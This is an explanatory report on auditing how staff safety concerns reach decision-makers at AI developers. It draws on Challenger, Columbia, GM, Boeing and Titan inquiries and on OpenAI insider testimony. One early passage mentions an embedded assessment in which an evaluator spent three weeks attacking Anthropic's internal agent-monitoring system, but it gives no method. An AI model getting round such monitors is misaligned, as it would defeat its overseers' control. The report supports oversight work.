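# Auditing escalation paths for staff safety concerns at AI developers

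## The path a safety concern takes inside an AI developer

An escalation path is the series of people and steps that takes a concern from the person who has it to someone who can act on it. Companies have long had such paths for reports of fraud, bribery and workplace misconduct. Developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also need them for safety concerns. A safety concern is a good-faith belief that a model, practice or decision could cause serious harm, whether or not it breaks any rule.

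AI developers wrote many of their own safety rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025. A safety framework is a company's own document on how it plans to keep catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, to an acceptable level. The people who carry out the framework know whether the company follows it, but customers and governments mostly do not, and neither do many insiders, including board members, senior managers and staff on other projects. An engineer may therefore be the first person to know that something is wrong, and for a while the only one. An auditor of escalation paths tries to find out whether what she knows reaches a decision-maker, meaning a person or body with authority to stop, delay or change the work.

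The auditor may belong to the company's internal audit team or to an outside firm. A newer option is an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments. Charnock and colleagues want them to cover, at a minimum, agent monitoring, the security controls on agents, and model alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Auditing staff reporting channels would go beyond that minimum, but Charnock and colleagues already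 list the access it would need, to interviews, message channels and incident reports.

### One concern, six stages

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new model in six days. Its evaluation team has tested the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and management will read the scores before approving the launch. While reading a test log for another purpose, an engineer sees the identifier of a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from before the final round of training, which improved the model's coding. If the identifier is correct, the scores are for an earlier version than the one due for release. But somebody could have reused an old label for a new checkpoint.

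Her concern has six stages to pass: noticing, deciding to speak, intake, triage, reaching a decision-maker, and a decision with a reply to her.

The engineer needed luck to notice the mismatch. She had access to both the test log and the release plan, which few people have in a company that restricts access for good security reasons. She also had to recognise the mismatch as a safety matter. Someone who had never read the safety framework might have taken it for untidy bookkeeping and moved on. Concerns lost at this stage leave no trace, so an auditor can only guess how many there are.

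Homewood and colleagues collected reasons why employees withhold information from outside reviewers. Some fear retaliation, which is any adverse treatment of a person because they raised a concern or helped someone who did. Others believe that nothing will change, want to protect a high salary, or worry that a confidentiality agreement forbids them to talk. Silence can also spread through a group when everyone in it gains from the same event, such as a model launch that raises the company's value. Most of these motives should apply equally to reports made inside the company, although worries about confidentiality should matter less there.

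The engineer must also decide whether to give her name. If she reports confidentially, the recipient knows her name but must not reveal it, while if she reports anonymously, even the recipient doesn't know it. Anonymity protects her from a recipient who would break confidentiality, but it makes it harder for anyone to ask her which log she means. If only four people ever open that log, the content of the report may identify her anyway.

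The concern first enters a reporting channel, a designated way to submit it such as a hotline, web form, email address or named officer. If the employee instead mentions it to her manager in conversation, there is no record for an auditor to find, and any follow-up depends on the memory and goodwill of one person, who may have signed off the test in question. Even in the formal channel, a web form with categories for harassment, expenses and conflicts of interest but none for model testing will push her towards choosing "other" or giving up.

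Triage is the first assessment of a report, which decides who handles it and how urgently. A lawyer or personnel officer who reads "the evaluation ran on the wrong checkpoint" may be unable to tell whether it matters, and may send it for comment to the team whose work is in question. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), guidance for prosecutors assessing how well a company polices itself, includes questions about whether the company routes complaints to the proper personnel and whether it uses timing metrics to keep its response prompt. Timing is the harder test in the engineer's case, because a target of ten working days, which would be reasonable for a complaint about expenses, would mean that her concern was reviewed only after the launch.

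In the fifth stage, the concern reaches someone who can hold the release. Charnock and colleagues list three places to which outside evaluators could take a serious finding: a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body (such as the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust), and a government body. A staff concern can in principle go to the same places. But each person who passes it up tends to shorten it, so "we may have tested the wrong model" can turn into "minor version discrepancy, team is looking into it". The concern can also stop with someone who has a senior title but no power over the launch date.

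In the last step, the decision-maker can order a new test, delay the release, or go ahead because the two checkpoints are similar enough. Someone must then tell the engineer the decision and the reasons for it. Companies can easily neglect this reply because the matter looks closed by then. But the reply gives her the chance to say that the decision-maker misunderstood her, and without it she has reason to believe, as some of her colleagues do, that speaking up changes nothing.

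### Why good steps can make a weak chain

Six stages have five handovers between them. Suppose that each handover succeeds 90% of the time, which most managers would call good. Of 100 concerns that somebody notices, 90 lead to a decision to speak, 81 enter a channel, about 73 get a proper triage, about 66 reach a decision-maker and about 59 end in a decision with a reply:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

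To deliver 90 of the 100, each handover would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

The 90% is an assumption and doesn't come from any company's records. Multiplying the five figures is also a simplification, because it treats the handovers as independent, so that a concern that has trouble at one is no more likely to have trouble at the next. Without independence, anywhere from 50 to 90 of the 100 concerns could get through, even if each handover still fails on 10. The total would be 90 if all five handovers failed on the same 10 concerns, and 50 if each failed on a different 10.

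In a real company the failures probably cluster, because whatever makes a concern unwelcome to a line manager also makes it unwelcome further up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of the 100 concerns are routine and pass each handover 98% of the time, while the other 20 threaten a launch and pass only 58% of the time. The average pass rate across all 100 is still 90% at every handover. About 74 concerns now arrive instead of 59, but they include only about one of the 20 that threaten a launch. An auditor who tests each step with routine concerns could miss this.

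### How safety concerns differ from fraud reports

Most existing practice for reporting channels comes from fraud and misconduct, and it fits the engineer's case badly because a fraud report usually alleges that somebody broke a rule. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted that many existing legal protections for whistleblowers cover only violations of the law. They gave an example close to the engineer's situation, in which a company violates its own safety policy when it releases a model and may create a clear risk without breaking any law. They suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk more broadly, as happens in cybersecurity.

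The facts are also harder to settle. An investigator can usually find out whether an invoice was false. Whether an earlier checkpoint is a fair stand-in for the final one depends on what the last round of training changed, and competent people can disagree about that. The rule may be unclear too. If the safety framework requires a test of the final version, the engineer is reporting a breach of company policy, which the U.S. Department of Justice says a reporting channel should accept. If it requires a test of a "representative" version, she is disputing what "representative" means. Homewood and colleagues warn that key commitments in these frameworks may be subjective or open to interpretation, so a reviewer may have to report that compliance is impossible to determine.

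Few people know the facts, so it is harder to find a second witness and easier to guess who raised the concern. Unlike in a fraud case, the manager on the other side may also be honest. A head of evaluations who thinks the earlier checkpoint is good enough may have weighed the evidence differently. Public disputes at AI developers are often of this type, and an investigator cannot settle them by finding a forged document. For example, The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* that a departing employee argued the company was not nearly careful enough, and a spokesperson replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

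### Unheard, or heard and rejected

If the launch goes ahead on schedule with the old test scores, the engineer can't tell from that alone whether her report went unread or the head of safety read it, asked two specialists, and concluded that the last round of training made no difference to the risk. An auditor would count the first as a failure of the path and the second as a success, even if the head of safety was wrong.

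A reasonable standard for whether a concern was heard has four parts. The concern reached someone with authority over the launch, in a form the engineer who raised it would recognise as hers. It arrived while a change was still possible. Someone who understood the technical point considered it. The decision-maker recorded reasons and sent them back to her. A concern can be delivered without being heard. This may have happened at OpenAI, where two employees emailed top executives about poor monitoring of models during testing and, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, got nowhere.

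An auditor needs to distinguish a concern that was considered and rejected from one that the escalation path failed to handle. If every rejected concern counts as a failure, a company can pass the audit only by giving every objector a veto, but if "we considered it" is always a sufficient answer, the company can approve any launch and call the process healthy. The auditor can tell the cases apart from the recorded reasons for the decision, and a missing record is itself a finding. Whether the reasons were good enough is a separate question for a reviewer of the company's safety judgement.

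### Design, operation and the paper-only channel

Financial auditors have for decades distinguished between design effectiveness, which is whether a procedure would work if everyone followed it as written, and operating effectiveness, which is whether it works in practice over a period of time. This distinction also applies well to escalation paths. It appears in *AS 2201*, a standard on the controls companies use to prevent or catch errors in their accounts. The standard is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

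A policy that allows ten working days for triage, with no faster route for concerns raised shortly before a launch, fails on design, however diligent the staff are. A policy with a 24-hour route passes on design but fails in operation if the officer who runs that route is on leave and nobody has named a deputy.

In a walkthrough, auditors follow a single transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and systems as staff and asking people along the way what the procedure requires. They can audit an escalation path on a small scale by following a safety concern in the same way. The U.S. Department of Justice similarly suggests that companies test a hotline by tracking a report from start to finish. Under PCAOB rules, asking staff is the weakest audit method, followed by watching them work, inspecting documents and, strongest, performing the control again independently.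 Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective, though less evidence is needed to conclude that it is failing. A company may pay thousands of invoices a month but see only a handful of serious safety concerns in a year, so auditors of an escalation path have far fewer real cases to follow.

A paper-only channel exists in a policy but does not carry concerns to a decision-maker. The term echoes the Justice Department's refusal to give credit for "merely a 'paper program'", quoted in a compliance chapter from the law firm Cravath. A channel can become paper-only without anyone intending it, for example when the owner of a mailbox changes jobs or a form still sends its contents to a team that a reorganisation dissolved. A year without reports does not show whether a channel works, since staff may have had nothing to report or may not trust it. Reading the policy does not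 show this either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gave one developer 25% for its speak-up culture, partly because the framework's text did not guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation. That is a fair comment on the text, but staff there may in practice speak more or less freely than the score suggests.

### The kinds of evidence

An auditor can use eight kinds of evidence to judge whether a path works. Inquiry reports are official reconstructions of disasters, in which investigators with legal powers traced who had warned whom and when. Insider accounts are what current and former staff have said, in public or to journalists, about raising concerns at AI developers. Published policies describe the channels a company claims to have, and an auditor can compare them with what laws and standards require. Contracts, mainly employment and severance agreements,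 may contain terms that deter people from using those channels. Anonymity checks are attempts to work out who wrote an anonymous report (re-identification) from its content, timing, style or system records. Case records are the company's files on past reports, which can be used to calculate figures such as the substantiation rate, the share of closed reports whose allegation the investigators found wholly or partly correct. Staff surveys record how willing employees say they are to speak up, including employees who have never filed a report. Simulated concerns are made-up reports that an auditor sends through a real channel to see where they end up, having decided the right outcome in advance.

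## Disaster inquiries into engineering warnings that never reached decision-makers

Inquiry reports are the most detailed evidence on how warnings move through an organization. The cases below come from spaceflight, cars, aviation and a submersible. In most of them, an engineer noticed the danger and raised it in time, but the warning stopped at a later stage.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, found that NASA had followed every step of its launch-approval procedure, but that engineers' warning about the joint still did not reach the people who approved the launch.

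The procedure had four levels. Contractors certified their own parts at Level IV. Project managers at NASA's field centres formed Level III, and those responsible for the boosters were at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, was at Level I.

On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that temperatures in Florida would fall well below freezing. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings sealing the booster joints had been at 53°F, and hot gas had blown past the first seal. In an 8:45 p.m. teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but would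 not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data and objected to a new launch criterion the night before a launch.

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers asked to leave their call with NASA for five minutes and took about thirty. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. The managers had some evidence on their side, including tests in which an O-ring still sealed after technicians had cut large pieces out of it. Then Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, asked Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended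 launching. Lund later testified that he had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, when he would usually have had to prove that it would work.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Within about half an hour, he and Mulloy called Aldrich. The written launch criteria required them to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, so they told him that bad weather at sea was driving those ships back. No criterion covered O-ring temperature, and they did not mention the argument they had just had. Mulloy told the Commission that it was a Level III issue and that Level III had resolved it. Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to take it to Level II, although his deputy had advised him that evening to alert Aldrich.

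At 5 a.m. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it had been resolved in discussion. He also saw Thiokol's fax recommending launch. Lucas was not part of the launch chain and did not pass the concern on. Rogers asked Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said no. The warning had gone through something like triage, a long technical discussion among competent people, but it stopped one step short of a decision-maker.

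In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing. Shuttle projects also had to log every in-flight anomaly for Aldrich's office, but the booster project did not log O-ring erosion because it did not class it as an anomaly.

Another warning did reach Aldrich that morning, but in weaker words than intended. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, though it did not cause the accident. Rocco Petrone, who ran the shuttle division at Rockwell, the maker of the orbiter, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. In the meeting, one of them said that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a reservation because nobody had asked him to stop the launch. The Commission also found Rockwell's position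 ambiguous, but it criticised NASA for seeming to want proof that launching was unsafe instead of proof that it was safe.

### Columbia

A block of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, sixteen days after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen the strike on film by the second day of the flight. They could not tell exactly where the foam had hit or how much damage it had done, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. According to a NASA case study (2013), formal procedures for requesting such images had long existed, but staff had rarely used them.

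The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* lists three separate requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, e-mailed his own engineering managers to ask whether they could "beg" for outside help. None of the three used the normal mission chain. Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, and the military began to prepare.

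NASA withdrew the request for pictures within 90 minutes of making it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had ended it. After Austin told her about the calls, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and she told others that nobody had one. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was doing the analysis. Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) reports her saying that she never received a formal request. Her statement and the Board's account can both be true, because the request no longer identified who had made it by the time it reached her.

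The Board also obtained personal notes that record Ham saying nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Nobody in the operational chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military cameras could see, and the Board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a press account of the Board's findings, reports that William Readdy, NASA's head of human spaceflight, later did not accept a Defense Department offer of satellite images.

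Meanwhile the Debris Assessment Team heard that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board asked what this meant, most members of the team shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad to get the pictures they needed to assess it. Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, and cited the NASA safety posters that told staff to speak up. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day he declined a mission operations colleague's offer to pursue the request through her own channels. The six stages in the previous section assume that a person decides to speak only once, but Rocha had already spoken, and after a refusal a person has to decide again, with worse odds.

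On 24 January so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some stood in the hallway. The team had relied on a prediction tool calibrated on debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. The team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the flight but stressed how uncertain this was. An hour later Don McCormack, who had received the briefing, summarised it aloud to the Mission Management Team without the charts, and he mentioned the uncertainty. Ham restated the finding as a matter of repairs after landing, and the official minutes left out the debris strike. Two days later Rocha wrote to McCormack that they had left Ham with the impression that the analysis was complete, and McCormack corrected this at the next meeting.

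Good news also reached more people than bad news. Bob Daugherty, an engineer at another NASA centre, simulated a landing with two flat tyres. He shared his worst result only with his own managers and a few selected engineers, but shared his favourable results more widely.

### General Motors

A warning about a faulty ignition switch circulated at General Motors for about a decade. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and similar cars, could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and left the airbags without power. GM recalled the cars in 2014. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, and its board hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to investigate. His team held more than 350 interviews and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

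In November 2004, GM engineers presented solutions for the faulty ignition switch to two committees, and neither acted, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Many more committees followed. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes Valukas's finding that committee members had failed to link the switch to the airbag failures. Valukas also tried to work out who could have ordered a fix, but Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports that he called the identity of any actual decision-maker "impenetrable". GM people had names for the habits behind this. The "GM nod" was when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing about it, and the "GM salute" was when they crossed their arms and pointed at someone else.

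The concern therefore cleared the early stages easily but failed at the fifth, because nobody at the end of the path accepted that the decision was theirs. An auditor who checked only whether the engineers' proposals had reached the right committees would have passed GM.

This inquiry was less independent than the two shuttle inquiries. Valukas chaired Jenner & Block, GM's outside counsel (Insurance Journal, *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch*, 2014), and he concluded that top officials, including Barra, knew few details. He told the Senate that his task was to find out why the recall had taken so long (Valukas, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2014).

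The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected that he had left out a decision of May 2004, when GM's senior recall committees accepted, after a dispute with the federal regulator, that stalling alone was reason enough to recall some other models. Six months later, the two committees took no action on the Cobalt. If the objection is right, people with the power to order a recall already knew that a stalling car was a safety defect, which makes it harder to attribute the delay to engineers who classed the Cobalt's stalling as an inconvenience.

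### Boeing and Titan

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress then required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, which reported in February 2024. The panel read thousands of pages of Boeing documents, reviewed staff surveys and interviewed more than 250 people, but did not trace individual warnings. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety. Staff were confused about which reporting channel to use, and some hesitated to report because they feared retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit of employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, which gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but the panel thought they could still do so through pay and furlough rankings.

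Concerns at Boeing were thus at risk in the second and third stages, before any engineer or manager could argue about them. It is unclear whether this has changed. Boeing said that submissions to Speak Up, its internal reporting system, rose several-fold in early 2024, after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The increase could reflect more trust, more problems or more attention. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the blowout, recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

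In the case of the Titan submersible, by contrast, the warning reached the company's leadership. In 2018 David Lochridge, director of marine operations at the vessel's operator, OceanGate, objected in writing to its condition and to the lack of testing on its carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate fired him. Titan imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The US Coast Guard's investigators reported in August 2025 that the company had used firings, and the threat of them, to discourage staff from raising safety concerns.

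Better intake or triage would not have helped Lochridge, because Rush, who rejected his warning, was the decision-maker. Lochridge needed to escalate past Rush, and he tried to by filing a whistleblower complaint with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Coast Guard investigators called OSHA's slow handling of the complaint a missed opportunity for the government to step in early.

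### Suppressed or normalised

These cases can look like managers hiding what they knew, and the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident leaned towards that reading in places. It criticised Marshall's habit of containing serious problems instead of passing them on, and concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. Its chapter on the history of the joint added that NASA had minimised the joint's problems in management briefings.

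The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival account, the normalisation of deviance, in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision. Engineers and managers saw O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, studied it, found what looked like a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. On this view, the damage looked normal by January 1986 to the people who knew most about it, so nobody had to break a rule or weigh lives against the schedule to approve the launch.

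Much of the testimony fits Vaughan's account. Hardy said openly that he would not overrule the contractor, and Reinartz invited dissent. Boisjoly himself had accepted flying with O-ring erosion at ordinary temperatures, and one of his charts gave the reasons. The Columbia investigators applied Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", to foam loss, which NASA first treated as a serious safety concern and later as a maintenance issue. Two flights before Columbia's last, NASA for the first time did not class a known loss of foam from that part of the tank as an anomaly.

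Normalisation does not explain everything. During Columbia's flight, Ham wrote to her boss that the rationale for flying after the earlier foam loss had been "lousy" and still was. The Board thought her attention had moved to the next launch, which NASA might have had to delay if the rationale failed. Schedule pressure describes this better than concealment or a sincere belief that the foam was harmless. Titan fits the suppression view best, but Rush was aboard when the hull failed, so he probably did not believe the warning he had punished someone for giving.

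An auditor should care which account is right because the remedies differ. If managers hide what they know, then protecting people who report concerns, giving them a channel around their manager and threatening to dismiss managers who conceal problems should all help. A hotline does much less against normalisation, since an engineer won't report something that she and her colleagues have already accepted. Normalisation calls for an outsider to re-examine the risks that staff have accepted. GM dismissed 15 people, but Barra and Valukas both agreed before Congress that the "GM nod" extended well beyond those 15 (Geier, 2014, *Barra focuses testimony on GM changes*).

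### Warnings that nobody counts

Inquiries can reconstruct a warning's path in ways no ordinary audit can. The Columbia investigators had Rocha's unsent e-mail and could compare a transcript of the meeting with its minutes. The Rogers Commission could ask both Reinartz and his deputy about the same call. The deputy had heard Thiokol recommend a delay, while Reinartz had heard questions that needed looking into.

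But these inquiries examined only warnings that preceded a disaster. Mulloy testified that his level worked through many problems that Aldrich and Moore never heard about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Level III managers settled 1,000 disputes without telling anyone above them, and settled 999 correctly. An inquiry would examine only the one they got wrong and find that they had failed to escalate it, though they hadn't escalated the other 999 either. This doesn't mean they should have escalated all 1,000, because Thiokol's objection might then have been one of a dozen that reached Aldrich that night.

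Mistaken warnings rarely come to light, for the same reason. Rockwell's worry about the ice is an exception, and a record of it exists only because something else destroyed the shuttle.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The inquiry's account of Columbia focuses on the foam strike, but at the first Mission Management Team meeting that discussed it, the strike came up after excess landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. The engineers who wanted pictures also eventually agreed that their analysis showed no threat. Titan's record needs similar care because the hull that Lochridge criticised in 2018 later cracked, and OceanGate replaced it before the fatal dive.

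Testimony about what would have happened needs the most caution. The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit, and the Commission judged a launch highly unlikely had the decision-makers known all the facts. Both may well be right, but every official who said so was speaking after seven people had died, and had a strong motive to believe that the information would have stopped the launch.

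### Tests an auditor can borrow

The cases suggest checks that an auditor can run on documents and in short interviews, without waiting for an accident.

- Take a dissenting recommendation in its first written form and compare it with what the decision-maker received. The number, the reason and the strength of the objection should all have survived. At Challenger, "do not launch below 53°F" reached Lucas as a concern that some people had raised and others had settled. A summary may go on top of the original but should not replace it.
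- Where a recommendation changed, look for the evidence that changed it, and ask each author of the first version, one at a time, whether they agreed. Silence on a conference call is not agreement.
- Ask every member of a committee, separately, who can stop the work. If they name different people, or name the committee, the path may have no end.
- When a manager has recorded that nobody needs a test or a delay, check whether she asked the people doing the analysis.
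- Read what a person must show to get a concern taken up. If she can show it only with the test she is asking for, the rule will turn away concerns like Rocha's.
- List the waivers and accepted deviations, count how often each has been renewed, and ask the next level up which ones it knows about.
- Find the route that leads past the chief executive, and find out how long the people at the other end take to answer.

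The auditor should sample mainly from decisions that turned out well, and include some objections that proved wrong, which disaster inquiries rarely record.

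## Insider accounts from AI developers, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have not had a public inquiry on the scale of those into the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters. The nearest substitute is what insiders have said in interviews, resignation posts, leaks to journalists and, more recently, sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Much of it stems from the OpenAI board's dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.

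OpenAI had a nonprofit board with the power to remove its chief executive. Four directors used that power to remove Sam Altman on 17 November 2023: Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Most of the staff asked for Altman back. By 21 November the company had agreed to rehire him, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

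### What the board did not hear

Toner's best-known claim is that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She made the claim on The TED AI Show, a podcast, in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, wrote in The Economist that they did not accept her and McCauley's account of events at OpenAI. On ChatGPT, they answered that the company had released it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They have a point, since some of the safety staff did not notice the launch either, and the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, so staff may have had no concern to pass on.

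Toner made another claim that matters more to an auditor. She said that on several occasions Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes worked. If she is right, the board would have got wrong answers even if it had asked the right questions. But she did not name a process or a date, or produce a document. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Taylor, in reply, cited an outside review of the dismissal and the "over 95% of employees" who had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Neither point settles whether the information Altman gave the board was accurate.

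The staff letter is weak evidence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, later testified that she signed it because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal but signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

Toner and McCauley have since made the general charge under oath, in video testimony that jurors watched in May 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Altman took the stand on 12 May and rejected testimony that depicted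 him as dishonest.

### Three versions of one safety review

The easiest claim to check concerns GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board, an OpenAI committee that evaluates models before release. At least three versions of the claim exist, and they differ on whom Altman allegedly misled.

- AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a list of press reports that the AI Whistleblower Initiative keeps, summarises a Wall Street Journal article of March 2025. In this version Altman told the board that the legal department had approved GPT-4 Turbo, and the lawyer concerned denied it.
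- Sutskever wrote a memo to the directors in 2023 with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Mira is Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and Jason is Jason Kwon, another executive. Here the person misled is a colleague.
- Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended at trial that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told "others" that it needed none.

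An auditor would need to know whether Altman misled Murati or the board. Misleading Murati may have made an executive lose an argument on false grounds, while misleading the board would have given false information to the people who could have stopped the release. Sutskever could not settle the question. Asked under oath whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, he said he did not know. He had thought he knew at the time, but his information came second-hand from Murati, and he had never asked Kwon.

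Campbell also testified about a separate release, saying that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Journal had reported the same test a year earlier. Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she worried about the precedent, since the company would need people to follow its safety processes reliably once models became more powerful. Her claim should be easy to verify, because a committee that evaluates models ought to have dated records. An auditor would then ask when the board learned of the test, and from whom.

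### The memo that did arrive

Murati and Sutskever had doubts about Altman well before the dismissal. Fortune (2025), drawing on the journalist Karen Hao, reported that in 2023 Murati told staff she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area). Murati and Sutskever's evidence reached the directors privately that autumn.

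According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from 1 October 2025, the independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, had been talking with Sutskever and asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". The screenshots in it came mostly, perhaps entirely, from Murati. He used a form of disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks, and he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

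Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and director of OpenAI, had been considering Sam Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". An evaluation engineer with the same evidence but less authority would probably have needed longer to find a safe moment, or given up.

Secrecy protected the memo but also kept anyone from checking it. One section alleged "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave Altman feedback, but Sutskever did not speak to the colleague who had sat in on their meetings. He did not check other second-hand stories either, and when asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether the directors had interviewed them. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and said he had since learned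 "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Most of this material was about management, and only part of it was about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes papers that seem to have a similar mix, including memos by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic. The New Yorker's reporters called the collection "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Even if no single document in such a collection raises a safety concern, together they bear on whether the board could rely on anything it heard about safety.

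### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents, held dozens of interviews and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a short summary but not the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

According to the summary on OpenAI's website, the lawyers found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down. The directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had also moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. The lawyers found that the decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

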